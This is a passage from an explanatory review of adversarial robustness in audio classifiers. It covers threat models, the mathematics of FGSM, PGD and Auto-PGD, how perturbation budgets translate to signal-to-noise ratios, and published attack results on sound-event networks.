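# Adversarial robustness of audio classifiers under FGSM and PGD attacks, and whether adversarial training helps

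## Audio classifiers, attackers and measures of robustness

An audio classifier is a model that takes a recording and returns one or more labels from a fixed list. A label may name a sound ("siren", "rain"), a spoken command ("yes", "stop") or the species of a singing bird. People use these models to search sound libraries, wake voice assistants and monitor wildlife. Transcribing speech is a separate task.

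Most audio classifiers today are neural networks, which have a weakness that researchers first described in image recognition. An attacker who can compute how the network's output responds to each input value can add a small change, often too faint to notice, that makes the label wrong. This change is called an adversarial perturbation, written δ. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are two standard ways to compute it. A model is robust to the extent that it keeps the right label despite such changes. The best-known remedy is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on perturbed recordings, computing the perturbations against the model as it trains.

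### From microphone to label

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals to produce the waveform, a sequence of numbers. *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) describes a typical format of 16,000 samples a second, each a 16-bit integer. On the usual floating-point scale, −32,768 becomes −1.0 and +32,767 becomes 1.0.

Few audio classifiers work directly on the waveform's samples. *PANNs* (Kong, Cao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a family of networks that remain common baselines. At the 32,000 samples a second these networks use, a ten-second clip is 320,000 numbers.

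The short-time Fourier transform cuts the clip into frames of 1,024 samples (32 milliseconds), fades each frame towards its edges, and computes how strongly each of 513 frequencies between 0 and 16 kHz is present. A new frame starts every 320 samples, so neighbouring frames share 704 samples. A bank of 64 filters then pools the energies into mel bands between 50 Hz and 14 kHz. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly matching human hearing, which is finer at low pitches. Taking the logarithm of each band's energy gives the log-mel spectrogram, here a grid of 1,001 frames by 64 bands. The spectrogram has 64,064 values, about a fifth of the number of samples in the clip, and discards the phase (where each wave is in its cycle).

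The logarithm turns ratios of energy into differences, so an attack that adds 0.1 to a cell on a natural-log scale multiplies the energy there by about 1.1, however loud the cell is. The same change therefore adds much more sound to a loud cell than to a quiet one, where the amount is minute.

Most systems then normalise the grid by shifting and scaling its values to a chosen mean and standard deviation. Gong, Chung and Glass (2021), in *AST*, scale their spectrograms to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, use a standard deviation of 1.

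The network takes the normalised grid and returns one score per class. If exactly one label applies, a softmax function makes the scores add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. If several sounds may occur together, a sigmoid function gives each class its own score between 0 and 1. A waveform s becomes a spectrogram x = g(s), and the network f returns the scores f(x). Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the true label. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss shows which way to move each input value. Because g is differentiable, the chain rule can extend that gradient to the individual samples of the waveform.

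### Models and datasets

The networks in this literature mostly fall into two families. Convolutional networks slide small grids of weights over the spectrogram and respond to local patterns. CNN14, the standard model of Kong and colleagues, has twelve convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, with about 81 million parameters. Spectrogram transformers divide the spectrogram into patches and use self-attention to combine information from all of them. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST) of Gong and colleagues uses 128 mel bands and overlapping patches of 16 by 16 cells. *Efficient Training of Audio Transformers with Patchout* (Koutini, Schlüter and colleagues, 2021) introduced PaSST, a similar transformer that drops some patches at random during training, which saves time and memory and discourages overfitting. Developers usually train these models first on AudioSet, a collection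 of about two million YouTube clips with 527 possible labels, and then adapt them to a smaller task.

A minority of networks take the waveform directly as input, and these have tended to score lower. On AudioSet, the best purely one-dimensional network that Kong and colleagues tested reached a mean average precision of 0.365, compared with 0.431 for CNN14.

Four datasets recur in robustness experiments:

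- **ESC-50.** Piczak, in *ESC-50*, offers 2,000 five-second environmental recordings in 50 classes, 40 to a class, from dogs and rain to door knocks. Soundata, a software library for sound datasets, describes them as 44.1 kHz single-channel extracts from the Freesound archive.
- **UrbanSound8K.** This is a set of environmental sounds in four-second samples. *Listening to the World Improves Speech Command Recognition* (2017) puts it at about a tenth of the size of the early Speech Commands release.
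- **Speech Commands.** Warden gathered 105,829 clips of 35 short words from 2,618 speakers, each a second long or less, through ordinary phone and laptop microphones.
- **BirdSet.** *BirdSet* (2024) combines about 520,000 training recordings of nearly 10,000 species with more than 400 hours of field recordings from eight sites for testing.

The models are very accurate on unperturbed recordings. Gong and colleagues reported 95.6% accuracy on ESC-50 and 98.1% on Speech Commands in 2021, and Koutini and colleagues reached 96.8% on ESC-50. Any weakness under attack therefore occurs in models that score close to the maximum on standard benchmarks.

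### What the attacker knows, wants and can change

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do. A threat model first specifies what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the output for a given input. Some authors place a gray-box attacker in between, with access to confidence scores, for example. In *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019) distinguish perfect, limited and zero knowledge, and their zero-knowledge attacker computes perturbations on one model and tries them on another. Researchers measuring robustness usually assume a white-box attacker, because a model that withstands the best-informed attacker should also withstand the others.

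Then there is the goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. For a recording with true label y it looks for

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the rules allow. A targeted attack aims at one chosen label t, and so minimises L(f(x + δ), t) instead. Turning a siren into anything but a siren is an easier task than turning it into a violin.

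The third element is where the attacker alters the input. An attacker may change the waveform, for example by uploading a doctored sound file, or change the spectrogram before it enters the network. Spectrogram attacks are simpler to compute and common in research, but in practice they require access to the software's internals.

The meaning of ε also depends on where the perturbation is added, so two papers can report the same ε for attacks of quite different strength. On a waveform between −1 and 1, ε = 0.01 allows each sample to move by 1% of full scale, about 328 steps of a 16-bit recording. On a normalised spectrogram, ε limits the change in each normalised value. Heinrich and colleagues divide their log-mel values by 13.162, so ε = 0.1 in their experiments allows a shift of about 1.3 on the original logarithmic scale, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Under the AST convention, ε =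 0.1 would be a fifth of a standard deviation.

### Spectrograms that no sound produces

An attack on the waveform always produces playable audio as long as the samples stay between −1 and 1, but an attack on the spectrogram may not.

The main difficulty is that the frames overlap. With a 1,024-sample frame every 320 samples, each sample away from the ends of the clip falls into three or four frames, so a click that appears in one column of the grid must also appear in neighbouring columns. An attack that changes each cell independently can raise the energy in one column and lower it in the next, in a combination that no waveform would produce. With the finer settings of Heinrich and colleagues, a 2,048-sample transform every 256 samples, each column overlaps with even more of its neighbours. Neighbouring frequencies are also linked, because a pure tone in a short frame always spills into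 adjacent frequencies.

Software can turn an altered spectrogram into audio by searching for the waveform whose spectrogram matches it most closely. The match is generally not exact, so the classifier may no longer mislabel the resulting audio. Subramanian and colleagues report that Kereliuk and colleagues addressed this problem in music genre classification by ensuring that the altered log-mel spectrogram could be turned back into sound with the Griffin-Lim algorithm, a standard reconstruction method.

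Another way around the problem is to allow only changes that could occur physically. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, let the attacker choose one gain per mel band and apply it to every frame. This approximates filtering the waveform, as a different microphone or room would. It also leaves the attacker far fewer parameters, 64 for CNN14 and 128 for PaSST, instead of one for every spectrogram cell. Spectrogram attacks without such a restriction are most safely read as tests of the network, which leave open whether anyone could play the attack through a loudspeaker.

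### Measuring the change and the damage

The measured size of a perturbation depends on the norm used. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, √(Σ δᵢ²). In a one-second clip of 16,000 samples, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 could be a single click of height 0.5 or a faint hiss that changes every sample by about 0.004. The ℓ∞ norm would be 0.5 for the click and about 0.004 for the hiss.

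Neither norm takes account of how loud the recording is. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) does. It compares the energy of the recording s with that of the perturbation, in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(Σ sᵢ² / Σ δᵢ²).

Suppose an attack changes every sample by 0.01. For a recording with a typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.1, the SNR is 20 dB and the perturbation has a hundredth of the recording's energy. For a quiet recording with an amplitude of 0.01, the SNR is 0 dB and the perturbation is as strong as the recording itself. A fixed ℓ∞ budget on waveforms therefore lets attackers add more noise relative to the signal in quiet clips. SNR is only a rough guide to what people hear, since a hiss that is inaudible under traffic noise may be noticeable in a pause.

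Three basic figures describe the damage an attack does. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test recordings that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate (some papers write "fooling rate") is the share of attacked recordings that the model gets wrong. Its denominator varies between papers, because many researchers attack only the recordings that the model labelled correctly before the attack.

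A hypothetical test set of ten clips shows the effect. Model A labels eight clips correctly, and the attack causes it to mislabel five of those. Model B labels five correctly, and the attack causes it to mislabel two of those. Clips mislabeled before the attack also count as wrong after it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 8/10 = 80% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Robust accuracy | 3/10 = 30% | 3/10 = 30% |
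| Attack success rate, over clips correct at first | 5/8 = 62.5% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Attack success rate, over all clips | 7/10 = 70% | 7/10 = 70% |

Over all clips, robust accuracy and attack success rate sum to 100%. Over the clips that were correct at first they do not: the sum is 92.5% for Model A and 70% for Model B. The link between them is then

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

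which for Model A gives 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. Judged by the 40% success rate alone, Model B looks like the sturdier system. It gets no more clips right under attack than Model A does, and three fewer without one; it simply had less to lose. A targeted attack adds a further complication, since it can fail to produce the chosen label and still leave the model wrong.

When a recording has several labels, such as a forest recording with four birds singing at once, "correct" has no single meaning. Heinrich and colleagues therefore compute average precision for each species and take the mean over all species. Average precision is higher when the model ranks recordings that contain the species above those that do not.

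Robust accuracy can also overstate how well a model would perform in the worst case, because a better attack may find harmful perturbations that the tested attack missed. Dettmer and colleagues therefore treat accuracy under attack as an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, which is sometimes much lower.

### Robustness where nobody attacks

Attackers have a reason to target some audio classifiers. Subramanian and colleagues mention surveillance systems that detect gunfire or explosions, and filters that detect harmful content in videos. But nobody has an obvious motive to deceive a bird-monitoring system, and Dettmer and colleagues concede that attackers are not expected in most applications outside security.

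Heinrich and colleagues use attacks to measure robustness. Recordings constantly change slightly even without an attacker, and they list different microphones, wind, traffic, and differences between cities and forests as causes. Their training recordings typically feature one clearly audible bird, while the test recordings come from fixed sensors that pick up all the surrounding sound. Adding random noise shows how a model copes with typical disturbances, whereas an attack searches for the worst disturbance within the budget. A model that withstood every change within that budget would also withstand natural changes of that size.

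A model that fails under a perturbation tuned to its own gradients may still cope well with wind noise, which is not tuned to the model. A change of microphone can alter a spectrogram by far more than a typical perturbation budget ε, and robustness within that budget does not guarantee robustness to such a change. Only experiments can settle whether adversarial training also helps with natural variation.

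Early results differ on how adversarial training affects performance on clean recordings. Dettmer and colleagues found that it made PaSST much more accurate under their filter attack but slightly less accurate on clean recordings, and that training took up to ten times as long. Heinrich and colleagues found that it improved average performance on clean field recordings of birds. The questions are whether adversarial training protects an audio classifier, what it protects against, and what its drawbacks are.

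## How FGSM and PGD change a sound

An untargeted attacker looks for the perturbation δ, within the budget, that raises the loss the most. There is no formula for that δ in a neural network, and nobody can try every combination of changes to the 16,000 samples of a one-second clip, so attackers use the gradient. FGSM computes the gradient once and takes a single large step, while PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. Both methods treat the input x as a list of numbers, which can be waveform samples or spectrogram cells.

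### One large step

Write L(x) for the loss on the true label and Gᵢ for its gradient with respect to the i-th input value. For a small perturbation, the first-order expansion of the loss is

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ Gᵢδᵢ.

An ℓ∞ budget lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. Where Gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε. In both cases the term adds ε|Gᵢ|, which gives

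δ = ε · sign(G), with a predicted rise in the loss of ε · Σ|Gᵢ| = ε‖G‖₁.

The ℓ1 norm ‖G‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The sign function discards the size of each entry, so an input value that hardly affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this formula. It needs one backward pass through the network, the same computation that supplies gradients during training. Earlier researchers had found adversarial examples with L-BFGS, an optimisation method too slow to run inside a training loop.

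FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation within the budget for logistic regression, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with ε = 0.25, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

### Why 16,000 tiny changes add up

If the gradient's n entries have an average absolute value of m, the predicted rise in the loss is εmn. This rise grows with the number of input values, even though no value changes by more than ε. If a one-second waveform has 16,000 samples, with ε = 0.001 and m = 0.1, each sample contributes 0.0001 on average, for a total of 1.6. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the true label's probability, a rise of 1.6 divides that probability by about five.

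Random noise of the same size changes the loss far less, because the effects of individual samples mostly cancel. If a coin toss decides whether each sample moves by +ε or −ε, the predicted change in the loss averages zero, with a standard deviation of ε‖G‖₂. When the gradient's entries are similar in size, that standard deviation is about εm√n, or 0.013 in the example. FGSM's predicted rise is about 126 (√16,000) times as large.

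The gap between white noise and FGSM is narrower for trained sound classifiers, at least when measured by how often the label changes. Subramanian and colleagues attacked 246 clips on each of five models at an SNR of 20 dB. White noise changed the label in 21% of cases and FGSM in 31%. These percentages do not measure the loss directly, because a label changes only when another class's score overtakes the top one. The first-order expansion also holds only for small perturbations, and a perturbation at 20 dB is fairly strong.

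The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the same argument for a linear classifier that outputs the sign of wᵀx, a sum of inputs weighted by w. Moving every input value by 2|wᵀx| / ‖w‖₁ in the unfavourable direction turns the score wᵀx into −wᵀx. Half that change brings the score to zero, which is the decision boundary. With 16,000 weights of size 0.001, ‖w‖₁ is 16, and a score of 0.08 drops to zero when each sample moves by 0.005. A classifier with twice as many weights of that size and the same score would need half the change.

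Researchers dispute how far this explains the weakness of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make networks behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, and that this near-linearity exposes them to attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the claim on image networks whose output is exactly linear within each region of the input space. If the explanation held, a clean input and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction.

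The paper's results rule out a strict version of the linear explanation, in which the slope stays constant all the way to the adversarial example, but the paper concludes more broadly that they falsify the explanation itself. FGSM can succeed even if the slope changes, as long as the gradient's signs remain a fair guide over most of the step. However, the predicted rise ε‖G‖₁ may be badly wrong for a large ε, which is the reason for taking smaller steps.

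### Many small steps

The basic iterative method in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) splits FGSM's single step into many. It starts at the clean input, moves every value by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign, trims any total change larger than ε, and repeats. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes this as essentially projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimisation under constraints, and uses random starting points. The attack is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss.

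With an ℓ∞ budget, PGD runs as follows:

1. Draw each δᵢ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient G of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α · sign(G) to δ.
4. Project δ back into the budget: set any δᵢ above ε to ε, and any below −ε to −ε. Trim x + δ to the valid range as well, which is −1 to 1 for a waveform.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken T steps.
6. If time allows, restart from step 1 with a new random δ. The attack succeeds on a recording if any of the runs changes the label.

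FGSM is the special case with one step of size ε from the clean input. The basic iterative method is the algorithm above without the random start and the restarts. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses the name PGD whether the attack starts at the clean input or at a random point, so readers cannot tell from the name alone where an attack began.

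To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on individual images from 100,000 random points. The final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers, so one run is a fairly good indication of the loss that gradient methods can reach. Restarts still made the attack stronger against their adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under a single 40-step PGD run, 90.4% with twenty restarts, and 89.3% with twenty restarts of 100 steps each. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by more than six percentage points.

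More steps take more time, because each needs its own forward and backward pass. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, timed both attacks on ten-second recordings of urban scenes. FGSM took 1.9 seconds per clip, and ten-step PGD took 6.6 seconds.

The step size needs as much care as the number of steps, because their product is the furthest that any one value can move. This product varies widely across published settings. *REVERB-FL* (2025), one of the audio examples below, deals with classifiers that many devices train jointly.

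| Work | Input | Steps | Step size | Furthest travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, at ε = 16 of 255 levels | Photographs | 20 | ε/16 | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 40 | ε/30 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, during training | Small photographs | 7 | ε/4 | 1.75ε |
| *REVERB-FL* | Spectrograms | T | ε/T | ε |
| Heinrich and colleagues | Normalised spectrograms | 10 | ε/5 | 2ε |
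| Bhattacharya and colleagues | Waveforms | 10 | ε | 10ε |

A random start can leave a value at −ε when the most harmful setting is +ε, so PGD may have to move it by 2ε. The settings used by Heinrich and colleagues allow exactly this distance. A total movement of ε is enough only if the value starts at the clean input and the gradient's sign never changes along the way, because a value that turns back even once can no longer reach the edge of the budget.

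Very large steps, by contrast, make the search coarse. When α equals ε and the attack starts from the clean recording, each sample can change only by −ε, 0 or ε. This probably makes PGD weaker than one would expect from ten iterations.

### A worked example with two variables

Take an input with only two values and call the changes to them a and b. Suppose the loss rises by

2a − 3a² + b,

and the budget is ε = 1. The gradient is (2 − 6a, 1), so at the clean input it is (2, 1). Both entries are positive, and FGSM moves to (1, 1). The first-order expansion predicts a rise of 2 + 1 = 3. The actual rise is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0. The term −3a² has no slope at the starting point, so the gradient there gives no warning of it, and by a = 1 it has cancelled everything that the attack gained.

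PGD with a step size of 0.25 does better. This run starts at (0, 0) to keep the arithmetic simple, so it is technically the basic iterative method.

| Step | Gradient before the step | New (a, b) | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.56 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (0.25, 0.75) | 1.06 |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 1.25 |

After the second step, the slope in a turns negative, so the attack moves back. After four steps, it reaches (0.5, 1), with a rise of 1.25.

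The second row also shows that an FGSM step half the size would have raised the loss by 0.75, more than the full step did, so a larger budget does not always make FGSM stronger. Kurakin and colleagues found something similar with photographs. FGSM halved a network's accuracy at the smallest budget they tried, 2 of 255 brightness levels, but raising the budget to 32 levels barely lowered accuracy further. Overshooting like this is one likely reason.

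PGD has not found the best perturbation either. The rise is largest, at 1.33, when a = 1/3 and b = 1. A fifth step moves to (0.25, 1), where the rise is 1.31, and projection keeps b at 1. The sixth moves back to (0.5, 1), and the attack then alternates between these two points indefinitely. A smaller step of 0.125 from (0.25, 1) would reach (0.375, 1), where the rise is 1.328.

### What Auto-PGD automates

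Croce and Hein introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size automatically. They criticised ordinary PGD for its fixed step size, which strongly affects the result. They also found that the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so running many steps does not guarantee a strong attack.

APGD begins with a step size of 2ε, so if it uses sign steps and starts from the clean input, its first move ends at the same corner as FGSM's, (1, 1) in the example. Each later move adds 0.75 times the new gradient step to 0.25 times the previous move. This momentum keeps the large early steps from changing direction too abruptly.

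The algorithm may halve the step size at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations, these come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 iterations, so the search explores for a long time before making finer adjustments towards the end. The step size halves if fewer than 75% of the moves since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at that checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far.

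APGD requires the user to set only the number of iterations. Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 image classifiers trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. On average, models kept 54.0% accuracy under APGD, slightly less than the 54.8% they kept under the PGD version that was most often the strongest. Most of the exceptions were models with gradient masking, whose gradients lead the attack in unhelpful directions. APGD's main advantage is that a badly chosen step size can no longer make a model look robust.

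### ℓ2 budgets and chosen labels

Under an ℓ2 budget, a large change to one sample leaves less for the others. The best linear step then follows the gradient itself:

δ = ε · G / ‖G‖₂, with a predicted rise of ε‖G‖₂.

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this step under the name "Fast Gradient L2". In the iterative version, each move is α · G / ‖G‖₂. If the total perturbation δ grows longer than ε, projection scales it by ε / ‖δ‖₂, which shortens it without changing its direction. An ℓ2 attack on a waveform can therefore concentrate on the few hundred samples that matter most to the classifier, whereas FGSM changes nearly all samples by the same amount. A single ℓ2 step can also overshoot. In the two-variable example with an ℓ2 budget of 1, it leads to about (0.89, 0.45), and the loss falls by 0.16.

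A targeted attack needs only two changes. The attacker computes the loss for the desired label t and subtracts the step:

δ ← δ − α · sign(∇L(x + δ, t)), followed by projection.

Each step makes the target label t more probable. Kurakin and colleagues used the label with the lowest predicted probability as their target. With a thousand image classes, an untargeted attack can succeed by making the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another, and we learn little about the network from such a mistake. An untargeted attack on a bird classifier might likewise make it confuse two similar warblers.

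### Attacking the waveform

To attack the waveform s, the attacker needs the gradient of L(f(g(s)), y), where g computes the spectrogram. Backpropagation through the network f gives the gradient for each spectrogram cell. The chain rule then carries this gradient back through each operation in g: the normalisation, the logarithm, the pooling into mel bands, the energy at each frequency and the Fourier transform. A sample that falls in four overlapping frames receives gradient contributions from all four.

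All these operations have usable derivatives if the software keeps track of them. Otherwise, the gradient stops at the spectrogram. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a front end that tracks these derivatives, connecting waveforms to existing classifiers.

Waveform attacks have two practical limits. A sample cannot exceed 1, so one already at 0.9995 can rise by only 0.0005, however large ε is. This weakens the attack somewhat on recordings that nearly reach full scale. Saving the result as a 16-bit file also rounds every sample to a multiple of 1/32,768. Rounding has little effect at ε = 0.001, which is about 33 of these steps, but it can erase a perturbation smaller than half a step.

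The logarithm causes a less obvious problem in quiet passages. Let A be the amplitude of the sound in one band, so that its energy is A². The logarithm of zero is undefined, and software often computes log(A² + c) with a tiny constant c. Its slope with respect to A is

2A / (A² + c).

With c = 10⁻¹⁰, the slope is 20 at an amplitude of 0.1 and reaches its maximum of 100,000 at an amplitude of 0.00001. Near-silent passages can therefore dominate the gradient. FGSM still moves every sample by ε, but an ℓ2 attack may use much of its budget on these passages.

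The first-order prediction also fails in these passages. Based on the slope at an amplitude of 0.00001, an increase of 0.001 should raise the logarithm by 100, but the actual rise is about 8.5. Small steps help because each new gradient reflects the noise the attack has already added.

The gradient is zero in complete digital silence. Software often pads short clips with zeros, and where the padding is longer than a frame, some samples have a gradient of exactly zero. FGSM doesn't change these samples, and neither does the first step of the basic iterative method. PGD's random start adds faint noise to the silence, which makes the gradient nonzero.

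### Attacking the spectrogram and turning it back into sound

An attacker who changes the spectrogram directly may produce one that matches no sound. To hear the result, someone has to reconstruct a waveform from a spectrogram that lacks the phase and the detail within each mel band.

*Adversarial Audio Synthesis* (2018), which trained networks to generate sound, found the spectrograms common in classification unsuitable for this reason. It used 128 evenly spaced frequency bands instead of mel bands, which left only the phase to estimate. For that it used 16 rounds of the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which starts with guessed phases. Each round builds a waveform, computes its spectrogram, keeps the new phases and restores the desired magnitudes.

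An attacker can run this reconstruction after the attack or during it, as *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (2015) did. After a gradient step, its method sets negative magnitudes to zero and uses Griffin-Lim to find a nearby grid that a real signal could produce. This plays the same role as the projection in PGD, except that the allowed region consists of possible sounds.

In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) attacked a spectrogram network on a collection of western music, reducing its accuracy from 81.87% to 12.09%. They then converted the altered spectrograms to audio and tested a different network, which takes waveforms, on the result. Its accuracy was 78.29% on the original recordings and 27.91% on the reconstructed ones. Spectrogram perturbations can thus survive conversion to audio and mislead a second network,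 though the reconstruction itself may have caused part of the second drop. Separating the two effects requires the waveform network's accuracy on unattacked clips reconstructed the same way.

### From ε to decibels

For waveform attacks, the link between the ℓ2 norm and the signal-to-noise ratio is exact. The energy of a signal is its squared ℓ2 norm, so

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖s‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂), and therefore ‖δ‖₂ = ‖s‖₂ · 10^(−SNR/20).

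A one-second clip with 16,000 samples and a root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude of 0.1 has an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 × √16,000, or about 12.6. An SNR of 20 dB allows a perturbation with a tenth of that norm, 1.26, and an SNR of 40 dB allows a hundredth, 0.126. *On Adversarial Robustness of Audio Classifiers* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses this equivalence to set attack budgets in decibels. The ℓ2 budget therefore scales with each clip's norm.

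For an ℓ∞ perturbation, the SNR depends on how much of the budget the attack uses. If every sample moves by the full ε, as it does under FGSM apart from clipping and zero gradients, then ‖δ‖₂ = ε√n. The clip's own norm is its RMS amplitude times √n, and the two factors of √n cancel:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(RMS / ε).

With ε = 0.001, a clip with an RMS amplitude of 0.1 has an SNR of 40 dB, and a clip with an RMS amplitude of 0.01 has an SNR of 20 dB. The formula gives the lowest SNR that the budget permits. PGD may change some samples by less than ε, which makes the SNR somewhat higher.

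Perturbations with the same ε can therefore differ in loudness, even within a single recording. Subramanian and colleagues show a glockenspiel recording in which the Carlini-Wagner method, another gradient-based attack, added noise to the silence at the end. The SNR of the whole clip does not reveal this noise because the loud notes supply nearly all of the energy.

No such conversion exists between waveform and spectrogram budgets. In a passage with an RMS amplitude of 0.1, a waveform attack with ε = 0.001 can raise the natural logarithm of a cell's energy by about 0.02. In a pause with background noise of 0.0001, the same attack is ten times as strong as the noise and raises the logarithm by about 4.6. For simplicity, both figures assume that the attack's energy is spread across frequencies in the same way as the recording's.

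A limit on a spectrogram's log-energies allows changes in proportion to the sound's amplitude, while a limit on waveform samples allows the same absolute change everywhere. If each spectrogram cell may change by 0.1 on the natural-log scale, before normalisation, its amplitude can rise by about 5%. That is 0.005 in the loud passage, five times the waveform budget, and 0.000005 in the pause, a two-hundredth of it. The spectrogram limit therefore acts like a roughly constant SNR of about 26 dB in every cell. Robustness to ε = 0.1 on spectrograms can't be ranked above or below robustness to ε = 0.001 on waveforms.

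## Attack experiments on classifiers without a defence

Given how FGSM and PGD work, small perturbations should mislead an audio classifier, but experiments are needed to measure how small. Since 2019, researchers have attacked networks that were not trained to resist attack and that take waveforms, mel spectrograms or several other representations as input. Nearly all of these networks failed under the strongest attack tried. The loudness of the perturbation needed and the success of weaker attacks varied much more.

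### Five sound-event models in 2019

Subramanian and colleagues attacked five networks that entrants in a 2018 sound-tagging challenge had published, using the same 246 clips for each network (six from each of 41 classes). Four of the networks compute a log-mel spectrogram first, and the fifth takes the waveform directly. All the attacks changed the waveform, and any wrong label counted as a success.

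FGSM at an SNR of 20 dB changed 31% of labels, ten percentage points more than white noise. Two iterative attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, succeeded on at least 97% of the clips for every model. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current input, steps towards the nearest decision boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Carlini-Wagner searches for a perturbation that produces a wrong label and is small in the ℓ2 norm. Neither attack has a fixed perturbation budget, so high success rates are unsurprising and the SNR is more informative.

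| Network | Input | Test accuracy | SNR, DeepFool | SNR, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | Log-mel | 80.9% | 52.5 dB | 52.1 dB |
| CRNN (convolutional and recurrent) | Log-mel | 84.4% | 49.4 dB | 50.6 dB |
| GCNN (gated convolutional) | Log-mel | 84.4% | 51.0 dB | 51.3 dB |
| DenseNet | Log-mel | 89.9% | 55.4 dB | 55.7 dB |
| DenseNet | Waveform | 86.1% | 41.8 dB | 45.6 dB |

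The columns average 50.0 and 51.1 dB, but the paper's summary gives 41.8 and 46.2 dB. By either set of figures, the iterative attacks needed less than a tenth of FGSM's amplitude and succeeded about three times as often.

DeepFool needed nearly five times as much amplitude to fool the waveform DenseNet as to fool the other DenseNet, and Carlini-Wagner needed about three times as much. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that raw-audio models might be more robust. That may be right, but the evidence comes from one pair of networks, and the waveform version still failed on almost every clip at a perturbation 40 dB below the recording.

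They also looked for an acoustic pattern in the mistakes and found none. DeepFool most often produced the label "Tearing", and Carlini-Wagner "Telephone", whatever the original sound was. In a targeted experiment on 36 recordings of six instruments, getting a cello classified as a violin was no easier than getting it classified as a snare drum. If similarity between sounds in the networks roughly matched human perception, the violin should have been the easier target.

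The SNRs in that targeted experiment look wrong. For Carlini-Wagner they range from 93 to 109 dB, about twice the untargeted figures, although a targeted attack should need a louder perturbation. At 100 dB, a recording with an RMS amplitude of 0.1 would have a perturbation of about 0.000001, which would be lost when the clip was saved as a 16-bit file. Applying the factor of 20 to energies instead of amplitudes would produce this doubling.

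### Comparing types of spectrogram

Log-mel spectrograms are the usual input, but Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022), in *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, trained the same image network, ResNet-18, on four different inputs: the mel spectrogram, the short-time Fourier transform (STFT) that underlies it, mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) and the discrete wavelet transform (DWT). MFCCs condense the mel spectrogram into a few dozen numbers per frame. The DWT compares the sound with short wave shapes instead of long sine waves.

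They used UrbanSound8K, ESC-50 and ESC-10 (a ten-class subset of ESC-50), resized the spectrograms to 128 by 128 pixels, and ran six attacks on them. The six included FGSM and two variants of the basic iterative method, PGD's predecessor. The table gives their results on UrbanSound8K at the most accurate setting for each representation. The fooling scores are areas under a curve, with a maximum of 1.

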